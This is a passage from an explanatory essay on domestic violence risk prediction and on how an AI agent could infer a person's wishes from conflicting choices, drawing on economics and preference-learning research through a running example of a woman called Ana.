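Two thirds of the women correctly predicted whether they would experience new violence. Predicting none for everyone would have been correct more often, because 74% experienced none, but it would have missed all 64 women who did experience new violence.

Women were not significantly more likely to overestimate their risk than to underestimate it. Griffing's shelter residents appeared too confident that they would not go back to their partners, and Bennett Cattaneo and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same optimism. This optimism does not seem to extend to predictions of violence, so a person may misjudge what they will do and still predict their partner's behavior fairly well.

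When women with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) misjudged their risk, they tended to overestimate it. But the women who correctly predicted violence had the highest PTSD scores. Among women who thought they were at high risk, these symptoms did not distinguish those who were right from those who were wrong, so the findings do not support giving a traumatised person's fear less weight.

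Women who used more alcohol or drugs were more likely to miss violence that was coming. The researchers suggest that using them to shut out a painful situation may also keep women from noticing warning signs. Women whose partners stalked them more were especially likely to predict violence correctly, perhaps because a stalker gives more clues to his intentions. A longer relationship did not make women more accurate.

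Women also often fail to foresee lethal violence. *Helping Women Understand Their Risk in Situations of Intimate Partner Violence* (Campbell, 2004) reports that only about half of 456 women whose partners or former partners killed or nearly killed them had accurately perceived that risk. Some women foresee the danger but cannot get protection. The RAVE study's *Final Report* (Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2005) describes a woman who told a judge that her former boyfriend would kill her. The judge released him, and he shot her at work. Afterwards the judge said her case had looked like hundreds of other assault cases that did not end in murder.

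### Combining a person's judgement with an instrument

A woman's errors may differ from an instrument's, so using both could help. In a 2004 study that Bennett Cattaneo and colleagues summarise, Heckert and Gondolf interviewed the partners of 499 men in treatment programmes for abusers. The women's ratings predicted new assaults over the next 15 months, even after the researchers accounted for known risk factors. The ratings did at least as well as two of the three instruments the researchers tested, but the Danger Assessment again did better.

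*Risk assessments by female victims of intimate partner violence* compares women's ratings with a statistical risk measure and also reports support for both as predictors. Risk assessment instruments may be improving. The NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, an Australian government agency, found that a model with only five risk factors predicted repeat victimisation with an area under the curve of 0.734. This is higher than any value in RAVE, though the two studies are not directly comparable.

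Roehl and colleagues advise practitioners to ask a woman how much danger she thinks she is in and to take her answer seriously, but not to rely on it alone. They also suggest using her answer as a quick first screen, followed by a fuller assessment. But many of the women who were later assaulted had rated their danger as low, so a screen that sent on only frightened women would leave out many who needed the fuller assessment.

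### Danger during and after separation

So far we have asked how likely violence is regardless of what the woman does. But someone deciding whether to leave or go back needs to know how each choice changes the risk.

*Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (Campbell, Webster and colleagues, 2003) compared 220 women killed by abusive partners or former partners with 343 abused women from the same 11 American cities who were still alive. Friends, relatives or others who knew the couple answered questions on behalf of the women who had died. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, separating from a partner after living together was associated with 3.64 times the odds of being killed.

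They then looked at how separation combined with control. The reference group is women who had not separated and whose partners were not highly controlling:

| | Not separated | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Partner not highly controlling | 1 | 3.10 |
| Partner highly controlling | 2.90 | 8.98 |

Separation is associated with roughly three times the odds of being killed whether or not the partner was highly controlling, but women with highly controlling partners start from a higher level of risk. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 women in the reference group is killed each year. Among separated women, the number would be about 3 in 10,000 if their partners were not highly controlling and about 9 in 10,000 if they were. Separation would then add two deaths per 10,000 women whose partners were not highly controlling, and six per 10,000 women whose partners were.

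Some of this difference may exist because women are more likely to leave the most dangerous men. When the researchers also accounted for threats and stalking, the figure fell from 8.98 to 4.07. The people who answered for the dead women may also have remembered the relationships differently than the women would have. But leaving seems to have been the immediate trigger for about a third of the killings, compared with about a tenth of the worst violent incidents that the surviving women described.

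The danger may be greatest soon after a separation. In *Femicide in Turkey between 2000 and 2010*, 90% of the women killed by former partners died within four months of separating. The figure includes only women who were killed, so it doesn't measure how likely a separated woman was to be killed.

For violence in general, the evidence is mixed but more favourable to leaving. In the year-long study by Bell, Goodman and Dutton, women who left and stayed away experienced the least abuse. *Does leaving an abusive partner lead to a decline in victimization?* (Ahmadabadi, Najman and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 study by Sonis and Langer in which leaving reduced the risk of further violence among low-income women.

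Their own study did not find a clear benefit from changing partners. They surveyed 1,265 Australians, 874 of them women, at about age 21 and again at about 30. Among women who had reported abuse at 21, 22.4% of those still with the same partner reported abuse at 30, compared with 17.8% of those who had changed partners. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with either a large fall in risk or a modest rise. For men the gap was wider, 31.9% compared with 18.6%, but it could also have been due to chance.

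Ahmadabadi and colleagues conclude that changing partners does not interrupt victimisation. But they counted abuse by any partner in the year before the second survey, up to nine years after the separation. Their results therefore concern whether people who leave one abusive relationship later enter another, and are little evidence of whether a woman is safer from her former partner in the weeks after she moves out.

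Leaving could reduce the chance of another assault and still increase the chance of being killed, because assaults are common and killings are rare. Assaults can also continue after a woman leaves. In RAVE, 69% of the women who completed the study were no longer living with or involved with the man when the study began, yet about a third of all who completed it reported another assault.

Fear of leaving can be as well founded as fear of staying. A person who stays because their partner has threatened to kill them if they go may be judging the danger correctly. How a person leaves may also affect the risk. Campbell and colleagues advise health professionals to warn a woman planning to leave not to tell her partner in person, but to go while he is out and leave a note or phone him later.

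Going back may not undo the danger either. In the same study, having ever left the partner or asked him to leave was associated with about three times the odds of being killed, even after the researchers accounted for whether the couple were separated. If Ana's partner is angry that she left on Monday, going home on Thursday may not lower her risk to what it was the week before.

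## What does going back reveal about what a person wants?

Ana had paid for a room until Sunday but chose to go home on Thursday, although going back may not make her any safer. An observer might naturally conclude that she wants to be with her partner more than away from him. Economists often reason this way. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla and so shows a preference that others should respect. The inference is safe in the child's case because the child can see both tubs, knows how both flavours taste, won't get into trouble for picking vanilla, and wants nothing from the choice except dessert.

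### What must hold for a choice to reveal a preference

Similar conditions must hold before Ana's return can show that she prefers living with her partner. She must know her options and have roughly accurate beliefs about where each one leads. She must not be under threat over any of them. Her aim must also be stable, so that the same things count in favour of an option on Monday and on Thursday.

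People often fail to consider options they have. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43% were in the plan six months into the job. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96% were in it. Being outside the plan therefore revealed little about whether an employee wanted to save. Complicated menus also put people off, and every ten extra investment funds were associated with a fall of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in participation. Ana's alternatives to going home involve shelters, benefit forms and perhaps a court order. If she does nothing, she will end up back home when her booking runs out on Sunday.

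A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer about what she wants, even when she considers every option. In surveys, workers rate their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so those who put all their savings into those shares may be confused about risk. People correct such mistakes mainly through experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes them a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Few people get that much practice at leaving a violent partner, and their mistakes can do far more harm. Suppose Ana goes home because she believes her partner has started counselling. If he has not, her return shows only that she would go back if he had.

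Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that a choice may not reflect a person's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by others, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Threats are not on the list, presumably because savers rarely face them. Someone who hands a robber their wallet would rather lose it than be shot, but that doesn't mean they want the robber to have it. If Ana's partner has threatened her sister, her return likewise reveals only that she would rather be home than stay away and risk harm to her sister.

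The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questioned whether a single stable aim lies behind people's choices. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that people who follow a moral code can act as if they had preferences they do not have. Two prisoners may each refuse to betray the other out of loyalty, even though confessing would shorten his own sentence. An observer who saw only their silence would misjudge what each wanted for himself. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected that economists expect one ranking to describe a person's interests, their idea of what they ought to do, and what they actually choose. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his view that choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which a person's own welfare may be only one.

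Sen used "commitment" to mean acting for a reason other than one's own welfare, even when this makes one worse off. In Rusbult's investment model, the word means something closer to an inclination to stay. Suppose Ana goes home because she promised her partner's dying mother to look after him. She knows her options, has no false beliefs and faces no threat, but her return still does not show that she expects to be happier there.

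Sen (1993) later argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values. Suppose Ana chooses home when the rented room is the only alternative, but chooses the rented room when an advocate also offers her a place in a shelter. Her choices violate Samuelson's weak axiom, because the shelter place she turned down should not affect how she ranks the other two. But her reversal makes sense if she took the offer as a sign that a professional thought she was in danger.

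### The case for trusting choices anyway

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over words because choices have real consequences, while talk usually has few. Going home puts Ana back within reach of a man who frightens her, so she presumably has a strong reason to go. What people say can also depend on who is listening. A shelter resident might tell staff she will never go back because she thinks that is what they want to hear.

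Stated plans can be poor guides to later behaviour. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none of them did.

People's choices can also reflect considerations they would struggle to put into words. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps system that learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

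The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang supports this argument. Participants' past choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their written instructions did (74% against 71%). To find out why, the researchers had Claude write instructions based on each participant's choices. These predicted 73% of later choices, nearly as many as the past choices did, so the problem was what participants had written rather than the use of words. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546.

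Past choices had the largest advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences did not fit the standard economic theory of risk. Each departure from the theory lowered the accuracy of predictions based on written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and of those based on past choices by 2.6. Participants with no departures were about equally predictable from either. Ellis and Huang suggest that complicated preferences may be harder to describe than to act on. If the same is true of complicated feelings, what Ana does might show what she wants better than what she says.

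Asking Ana whether to trust her choices or her instructions might not settle the matter. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Although 82% of participants chose the AI agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, they picked the better agent no more often than chance, mostly because they misjudged which one it was.

There is also a political argument for relying on people's choices to infer what they want. An observer who sets aside a person's choice must replace it with something else, often the observer's own opinion. Beshears and colleagues accept that people make mistakes, but say they would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if they had to pick one.

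These are good reasons not to dismiss Ana's return as a symptom. But the argument from cost shows only that she had a strong reason to go home, and a threat can be a strong reason too. The lottery experiment shows that choices are slightly better evidence than words, but its lotteries had known odds, money prizes and no threats. They therefore met all the conditions that make choices good evidence, and those conditions may not hold for Ana.

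A model can also predict a person's choices well without identifying what they want. If Ana's partner threatens her sister every time Ana leaves, her past returns may predict the next one perfectly without showing that she wants to go back. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

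### Two reasons for the same return

A formula that economists and AI researchers both use shows why attachment and threat can look the same from outside. It assumes that people usually choose the better option, and that they do so more reliably when the gap between the options is larger:

chance of staying = e^(β × value of staying) / (e^(β × value of staying) + e^(β × value of leaving))

This is the logistic choice rule, which AI researchers often call Boltzmann rationality. The parameter β (beta) measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β they almost always take the better option. Rawat and Rust explain that a person's choices may look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees, so economists can use the rule without believing that people actually choose at random.

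Suppose Ana is attached to her partner, so staying is worth 2 to her and leaving is worth 0. Now suppose instead that she is unhappy at home, where staying is worth −1, but her partner has threatened her and leaving is worth −3. These numbers are invented, and in both cases staying is worth 2 more than leaving. With β = 1, the formula gives an 88% probability of staying in both cases, since e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 for attached Ana and e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.368 / 0.418 for threatened Ana.

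Now suppose that someone removes the threat, so that leaving is worth 0 in both versions.

| | Staying | Leaving | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Threatened | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Attached, after the change | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Threatened, after the change | −1 | 0 | 27% |

An observer can learn which version was true by seeing what Ana does when her options change, but not by watching her go home a hundred times under the old conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a general result of this kind. If the model of choice is right, an observer can identify what a person values by watching them in two sufficiently different environments.

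A single choice after the threat had gone would still leave some doubt. If an observer first thought the two versions equally likely and Ana stayed, the probability that she was attached would rise to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If she left, it would fall to about 14%.

Real changes also rarely affect only one thing. If the police arrest Ana's partner, they remove the threat, but they also remove him from the flat, so staying no longer means living with him. A month's rent from a friend would be a better test of whether money was keeping her there, though it would not test whether the threat was.

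Asking Ana what she wants has an advantage that the argument from cheap talk leaves out, because she can answer about circumstances she is not in. An agent usually cannot remove a threat, but it can ask her what she would do if nobody could hurt her or her sister and she had somewhere to live. Beshears and colleagues point out that researchers can ask about preferences at times and in contexts where they could not observe a choice. Ana's answer might be wrong, since she would be imagining a life she may not have had for years, but while the threat lasts, her choices cannot show what she would do without it.

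### Why watching cannot settle what a person wants

In the logistic example, we assumed that we knew how Ana turns values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p is the decision procedure, including all the person's biases and mistakes, that turns those values into behaviour. The resulting behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R).

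An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π, and has to work out both the planner, p, and the reward function, R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the first could be any number, because the second can make up the difference.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate, and describe three:

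- An indifferent planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants, so the reward can be zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It fits if the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

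Suppose that Ana leaves after frightening evenings and goes home after apologies. Four accounts of what she wants fit this behaviour perfectly. A sensible one is that she wants both her partner and safety, and weighs them imperfectly. If we assume the indifferent planner, she wants nothing and leaves and returns by reflex. If we assume the greedy planner, leaving on Monday and returning on Thursday were each exactly what she wanted, and she can never make a mistake. If we assume the anti-greedy planner, everything she does is a mistake.

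When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The degenerate pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines of code can build them from a description of what the person does. A sensible pair has to specify more, such as how far fear distorts Ana's judgement and in which situations, so Occam's razor favours the absurd ones.

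Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible reading, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues low reward, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about degenerate and reversed pairs of planner and reward for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. They argue only informally that sensible readings are more complex.

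More data would not solve the problem, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Changing the options in the logistic example does not solve it either. Suppose that staying is worth 1 to Ana, leaving under threat is worth 3, and β is −1, so that she tends to choose what she likes less. The formula again gives an 88% chance of staying. If removing the threat lowers the value of leaving to 0, her chance of staying falls to 27%, as before. On this reading, Ana liked the threat and acted against her own wishes. We reject this reading because we assumed, before seeing her choices, that people dislike threats.

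A once-respectable Freudian theory explained why abused women went back to their partners by claiming that they needed pain rather than wanting to avoid it. The theory of learned helplessness assumed that they had ordinary wants and explained their returns by a change in how they made decisions. A woman's return alone could not show which theory was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions, and they concern which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. In Ana's case, it would help to assume that people dislike pain and threats, choose better when they are calm and have decent alternatives, and are usually sincere when they say in private what they want. It would also help to treat later regret as some evidence of a mistake. Most of us make these assumptions without thinking, and we need them to understand each other.

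But "nobody in her right mind would go back to him" is an assumption of the same kind, and an observer who starts from it will see every return as confirmation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. An AI agent's developers have to make such assumptions, but they can state them so that others can object.

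### Modelling a person's mistakes

Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several methods to get closer to what people want. One is to make people choose without a default. Another is to give more weight to later choices, because experience corrects mistakes. A third is to average across many people, which cancels out random errors but not obstacles common to most of the group. If most of the women in a shelter have nowhere to live, for example, the proportion who return will partly reflect the housing market.

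They also propose building an explicit model of people's biases, which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did. Their program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and calculates how well each explains what a person did. In one example, someone goes out to eat three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Counting visits suggests that they prefer doughnuts, but on the way to the café they take a long detour around a doughnut shop, as they might if they preferred the café but expected to give in to temptation. The program put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed.

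This shows that the option a person chooses most often need not be the one they prefer. But 59% is not far above 50%, and the human answers had a margin of error of seven percentage points, which makes them compatible with an even split. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because they assumed that people are good at reading others in simple, familiar situations. Abuse is neither simple nor familiar to most people, and past theories about why women stay give little reason to trust outsiders' guesses.

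Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that watching a person can completely fail to reveal what they want when they misperceive outcomes. Suppose that Ana's partner is kind on 40% of days. She remembers all of the good days as good, but also half of the bad ones, so she thinks he is kind on 70% of days (40% plus half of 60%). A woman whose partner really was kind on 70% of days, and who remembered them accurately, would follow the same pattern of choices if she started with the same beliefs and learned in the same way. An observer who saw only their actions could never tell the two women apart.

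Biechy and colleagues also model a person with confirmation bias, who discounts an option's bad outcomes more the surer they are that the option is good. This person may stay with a worse option forever. That weakens the case for trusting later choices, because experience can't correct a mistake the person doesn't notice.

The proposed test for confirmation bias is to make an option fail many times in a row and see whether the person gives it up. Even in theory, the test misses some fixed biases. For example, a person who overlooks some good outcomes will react to a run of failures just as an unbiased person does. For Ana, the test would mean arranging for her partner to mistreat her, which nobody could justify. The only acceptable way for an agent to experiment with her options is to improve them.

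*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems with people's feedback, proposes varying β from one response to another, so that responses probably affected by a bias count for less. An agent could use the same method to discount messages that Ana sends in a panic. But Ana was frightened when she asked for help on Monday, so the method would discount that request and give full weight to her decision to return.

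*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what suits them. An observer can generally infer which action such a person prefers in each situation, but can infer little about how strongly they prefer it without an added assumption such as logistic choice. If Ana is still learning what living alone is like, her return might show that she prefers home, but not how strongly.

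### Getting the options right

An agent can also misjudge what a person wants by being wrong about which options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they do not notice a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

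The same error can make an agent believe that Ana wants danger. Suppose the owner of the rented room has cancelled her booking, so on Thursday she can only go home or sleep in her car. She rates the car 0 for safety and home 1. The agent does not know about the cancellation or the car. It thinks she could also have gone to her sister's, which scores 2, or to a friend's flat, which scores 3. The agent considers two explanations, equally likely at first: either she values each option at its safety score, or she seeks danger and values it at minus that score. With β = 1, the agent draws the following conclusions from her decision to go home.

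| Options the agent thinks Ana had | Probability that she seeks danger |
|---|---|
| Home, car (the truth) | 27% |
| Home, car, sister's, friend's flat | 73% |
| Home, sister's, friend's flat | 88% |

In the last row, home is the least safe place on the agent's list, so Ana appears to have chosen it because it is dangerous. Adding the car to the list shows that she turned down something worse, but the agent still reaches the wrong conclusion because it also counts two safer places among the options she turned down.

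Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where a robot learned from a simulated person's routes across a grid. They measured regret, or how much worse the robot did by the person's own standards than it would have done with a correct list of the person's options. When the robot's list included a better option that the person lacked but left out none of the real ones, mean regret was 0.228. When the list also left out some real options, mean regret was 2.059, and the worst case was 24.7. Most runs in both conditions had little or no regret, so the averages mainly reflect a few much worse runs.

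A list that was merely too long did no harm on average, provided the best option really was open to the person. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a long list and checking it with the person. The check matters more in a case like Ana's, where the table shows that the long list still leaves the agent 73% confident in something false. The single question "Could you have stayed at your sister's?" could correct the error.

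### Putting words and choices together

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to learn from both what people do and what they say, by treating their words as choices too. Words are then informative partly because of what the person could have said instead. If someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said that, so the robot should infer that they want it to go somewhere else.

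On Thursday, Ana wrote only "Tell him I'm coming home". If she was free to write "I'm still scared, but I have nowhere to go", her not writing it is some evidence that having nowhere to go was not her reason for returning. If her partner reads her messages, she could not safely have written the longer sentence, and its absence means little. An agent therefore needs to consider what else she could have said, as well as what else she could have done, when it interprets her words and actions. Jeon and colleagues note the risk of misjudging options the agent can't see.

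They also suggest that the kind of response a person gives can be evidence of what that person wants. Ana asked the agent to write to her partner but did not ask it to cancel the room. She may be keeping the room as a way out, or she may have forgotten it.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying together how likely each one is, given what the person wants. Suppose that Ana's reply to her partner on Tuesday, her reply on Wednesday and her instruction on Thursday are each three times as likely if she wants to be at home as if she does not. Starting from even odds, the three together give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%, that she wants to be at home. But the multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given what she wants. If a single threat on Tuesday morning led to all three messages, the later two add no evidence, and the odds are at most 3 to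 1, or 75%. An agent that counts every message separately will become more confident that Ana wants to be at home each time a controlling partner makes her write.

Some conflicts between what people say and what they choose come from how an observer measures them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who said an attribute mattered to them favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on measures of the attribute calculated from the text.

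An agent could make the same mistake with Ana. If she says she wants to be safe, and the agent measures safety by her distance from her partner, her return will look like a contradiction. But she may feel safer where she can see what mood he is in. The agent would have to ask what she means by "safe" before it could tell whether going back contradicts what she said.

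## When a person's wishes reverse, which should count?

Suppose Ana's agent had answered every question so far and found that she wrote both messages freely, that her options did not change between Monday and Thursday, and that she meant what she said each time. It still could not determine what to do, because she sincerely wanted incompatible things on the two days.

Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when they change over time, so that a person disagrees now with a choice they will make later. Someone who expects this may want a commitment device, an arrangement that limits their later choices. John's *When Commitment Fails* gives the example of shopping with a fixed amount of cash and no credit cards.

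### A model with two selves

Aizer and Dal Bó (2009), in *Love, hate and murder*, applied this idea to violent relationships. They assume that a woman values the relationship less just after her partner has attacked her, and that its value to her recovers over time. They therefore model her as an earlier self, who decides soon after the violence whether to report him to the police, and a later self, who decides whether to drop the charges. Under a no-drop policy, prosecution continues even if the victim asks to drop the charges, so the later self has no decision to make.

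The model has three quantities. Both selves lose m if the relationship ends. Because of the violence, the earlier self values staying at −h, while the later self values it at 0, as if nothing had happened. Reporting has an immediate benefit r, which is negative if it mainly brings stigma or angers the man. Let m = 4, h = 6 and r = −1.

| What happens | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
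|---|---|---|
| She says nothing | −6 | 0 |
| She reports him, then drops the charges | −7 | −1 |
| She reports him and the prosecution goes ahead | −5 | −5 |

If the later self can drop the charges, she will, because dropping them gives her −1 and going ahead gives her −5. The earlier self foresees this, so she expects −7 from reporting and −6 from silence, and she stays silent. Under a no-drop policy, reporting gives her −5, so she reports him. In general, she prefers a binding report to silence when h is greater than m − r, which is 5 here.

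Compared with silence, the policy leaves the earlier self one point better off and the later self five points worse off. We can therefore use the model to explain why someone might want to bind herself, but not to judge whether she is right to do so.

Commitment can also deter a woman from reporting. Suppose violence lowers the value of staying by only 2, and the police would take the man away for the night, which is worth 1 to her (r = 1). If she can drop the charges later, reporting is worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is better than −2 for silence, so she calls the police. Under a no-drop policy, she can get the one safe night she wants only by accepting a prosecution, so reporting is worth 1 − 4 = −3 and she does not call.

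In the model, the earlier self can also commit by killing her partner, which ends the relationship and brings a legal penalty c. With m = 4, r = −1, c = 10 and h = 16, her payoff is −14 if she kills him, −16 if she stays silent, −17 if she files a report that she will later withdraw, and −5 if she files a report that she cannot withdraw. Killing him is her best option unless withdrawal is ruled out, so Aizer and Dal Bó predicted that no-drop policies would reduce killings of violent men.

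### Do women want to be bound?

Aizer and Dal Bó tested the predictions with data from six Californian counties between 1990 and 2000. No-drop policies were associated with 14% more emergency calls about domestic violence. The estimate uses only 66 yearly county figures, only three counties adopted a policy during the period, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Arrests rose by 14 to 23%, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for, but this may be because police arrest more readily when they know that a prosecution will follow.

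They studied killings using data from 49 large cities between 1976 and 1996. They report that 15 to 22% fewer men were killed by their partners after a city adopted a no-drop policy. Cities averaged about seven such killings a year, so this is a fall of one or two per city. The main estimates are slightly less than twice their standard errors, so they are only suggestive. Killings by people other than partners did not change significantly. Leaving out any single city did not significantly change the results.

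A woman whose wishes never changed could still welcome a policy that stops her from dropping charges, because her partner would have nothing to gain by threatening her until she dropped them. Aizer and Dal Bó reject this rival explanation on the grounds that violence against women should then have fallen, and they detected no fall in killings or in hospital admissions for assault. But their central estimate for women killed is a fall of about 12%, and the margin of error, from a fall of roughly 30% to a rise of roughly 10%, is too wide to rule the explanation out. Hospital records also don't capture threats that succeed without violence.

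There are other possible explanations. A well-publicised policy may have led women to report more by persuading them that the authorities would take them seriously, without changing what they wanted. Killings of men by their partners were also falling across the country, from about 1,400 a year to fewer than 500, and adjusting for each city's trend may not fully account for that decline.

The theory also requires women to foresee that they will change their minds, but women in shelters often seem to underestimate their chance of returning. Aizer and Dal Bó suggest that foresight comes with experience. They found a larger fall in killings among men aged 35 to 54 (34%) than among younger men (21%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

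Some women endorse the policy afterwards. One who would otherwise have gone back to her partner told researchers, "I am glad they stuck with it and enforced the laws." She may have wanted protection from her own longing or from her partner's threats, and her words fit either explanation. The difference would matter to Ana's agent because the two call for different help.

### Four rules, tried on Ana

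An agent could follow the latest wish. People are entitled to change their minds, and on Thursday Ana knows everything she knew on Monday plus what she learned in three days away. She will also live with the result, and the agent doesn't have to decide which wish reflects what she really wants. But suppose she asks for a room at nine o'clock, her partner walks into the kitchen, and at twenty past nine she writes "forget it". Her latest wish is then one she expressed in front of him. Even without pressure, an agent that cancels the room on Thursday may be unable to get it back if she wants it on Friday.

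Another rule is to follow the wish she held when she was calmest. *Constructive Alignment* summarises research in which hunger and arousal changed how patient people were and how they judged risks, and most of us have regretted something we decided in anger. But a person can also be calm because she has stopped thinking about a danger that is still there. If Ana's partner held a knife on Monday and sent flowers on Thursday, she may be calmer on Thursday because she is thinking about the flowers. The later self in Aizer and Dal Bó's model is calm in this way, since she judges the relationship as if the violence had not happened.

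The agent might instead follow the wish that Ana has held most often. This gives little weight to passing moods, and a wish that recurs month after month probably reflects something lasting. Suppose Ana wants to be at home on 80 evenings out of 90 and wants to leave on the other ten. The agent would then favour staying. But if her partner hit her on those ten evenings, the agent would be dismissing her best reason for leaving as a passing mood.

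The agent's own replies can also affect the count. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people's repeated choices may reflect the influence of what they saw earlier, and that a user's next request may partly reflect an AI's previous replies. If Ana's agent has responded warmly each time she mentioned missing her partner, it may have helped produce the majority it is counting.

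The last candidate is the wish Ana would have if she were informed and free, which is close to Arneson's idea of ideally considered preferences. It deals with the failures above by excluding any wish that exists only because of a threat, a panic or a lapse of memory. But nobody can ask this hypothetical Ana what she wants, so whoever applies the rule can easily attribute their own opinion to her.

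Acting on a correct answer could also be dangerous. If Ana had nothing to fear, she might tell her partner in person that the relationship is over and keep the flat, but in her real situation he might attack her for trying. The agent would do better to ask what an informed Ana would want the real Ana to do in her actual circumstances, though it would still be guessing.

### What survives when choices conflict

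None of these rules is safe on its own, though an agent may not need one for every decision. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) looked for a way to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict, without guessing at their underlying aims. They say that, roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In standard theory, a single choice reveals a preference, but they require the choice to hold under every condition they accept as relevant, including different times of choosing.

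Ana chose the room over home on Monday and home over the room on Thursday, so their test does not rank the two. But suppose that on both days she would want any room booked for her to be one that she can cancel and her partner can't find. The agent can act on those preferences without deciding whether she should go home.

The drawback of this test is that a single reversal removes a ranking. If Ana chose to stay away 99 times and to return once, the test would rank neither option above the other, just as if she had split her choices evenly. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out some choices, such as those a person makes when confused or manipulated. That would justify ignoring a message her partner dictated. It would be harder to defend leaving out Monday's choice because she was afraid, or Thursday's because she missed him.

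Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar dispute over someone who chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the advance choice because temptation has not yet distorted it. Others trust the later one because the person doesn't feel what is at stake until then. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of a person's situation rather than a distortion, since a meal really is worth more to a hungry person. If we treat fear the same way, Ana's wishes no longer conflict, because she consistently prefers the room when she is frightened and home when she is not. The comparison is imperfect, because eating lunch doesn't make anyone hungrier at dinner, whereas going home on Thursday may affect how much danger Ana is in the next time she is frightened.

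The no-drop policy also fails to produce an improvement that both selves accept. In the first example above, the earlier self prefers prosecution to silence and the later self prefers silence. Adding their scores favours silence, at −6 against −10 for prosecution, but only if a point means the same to both selves and both deserve equal weight. The sum cannot settle which self should count, because it already assumes that they count equally.

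### Is it a defect to be divided?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that inner division like Ana's is a problem in itself, apart from the choice she faces. Frankfurt (2005) called it a "profound threat to our well-being" that can leave people uncertain, ambivalent and dissatisfied with themselves. In an earlier work he called ambivalence "a disease of the will", a phrase that Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, quote to argue against it.

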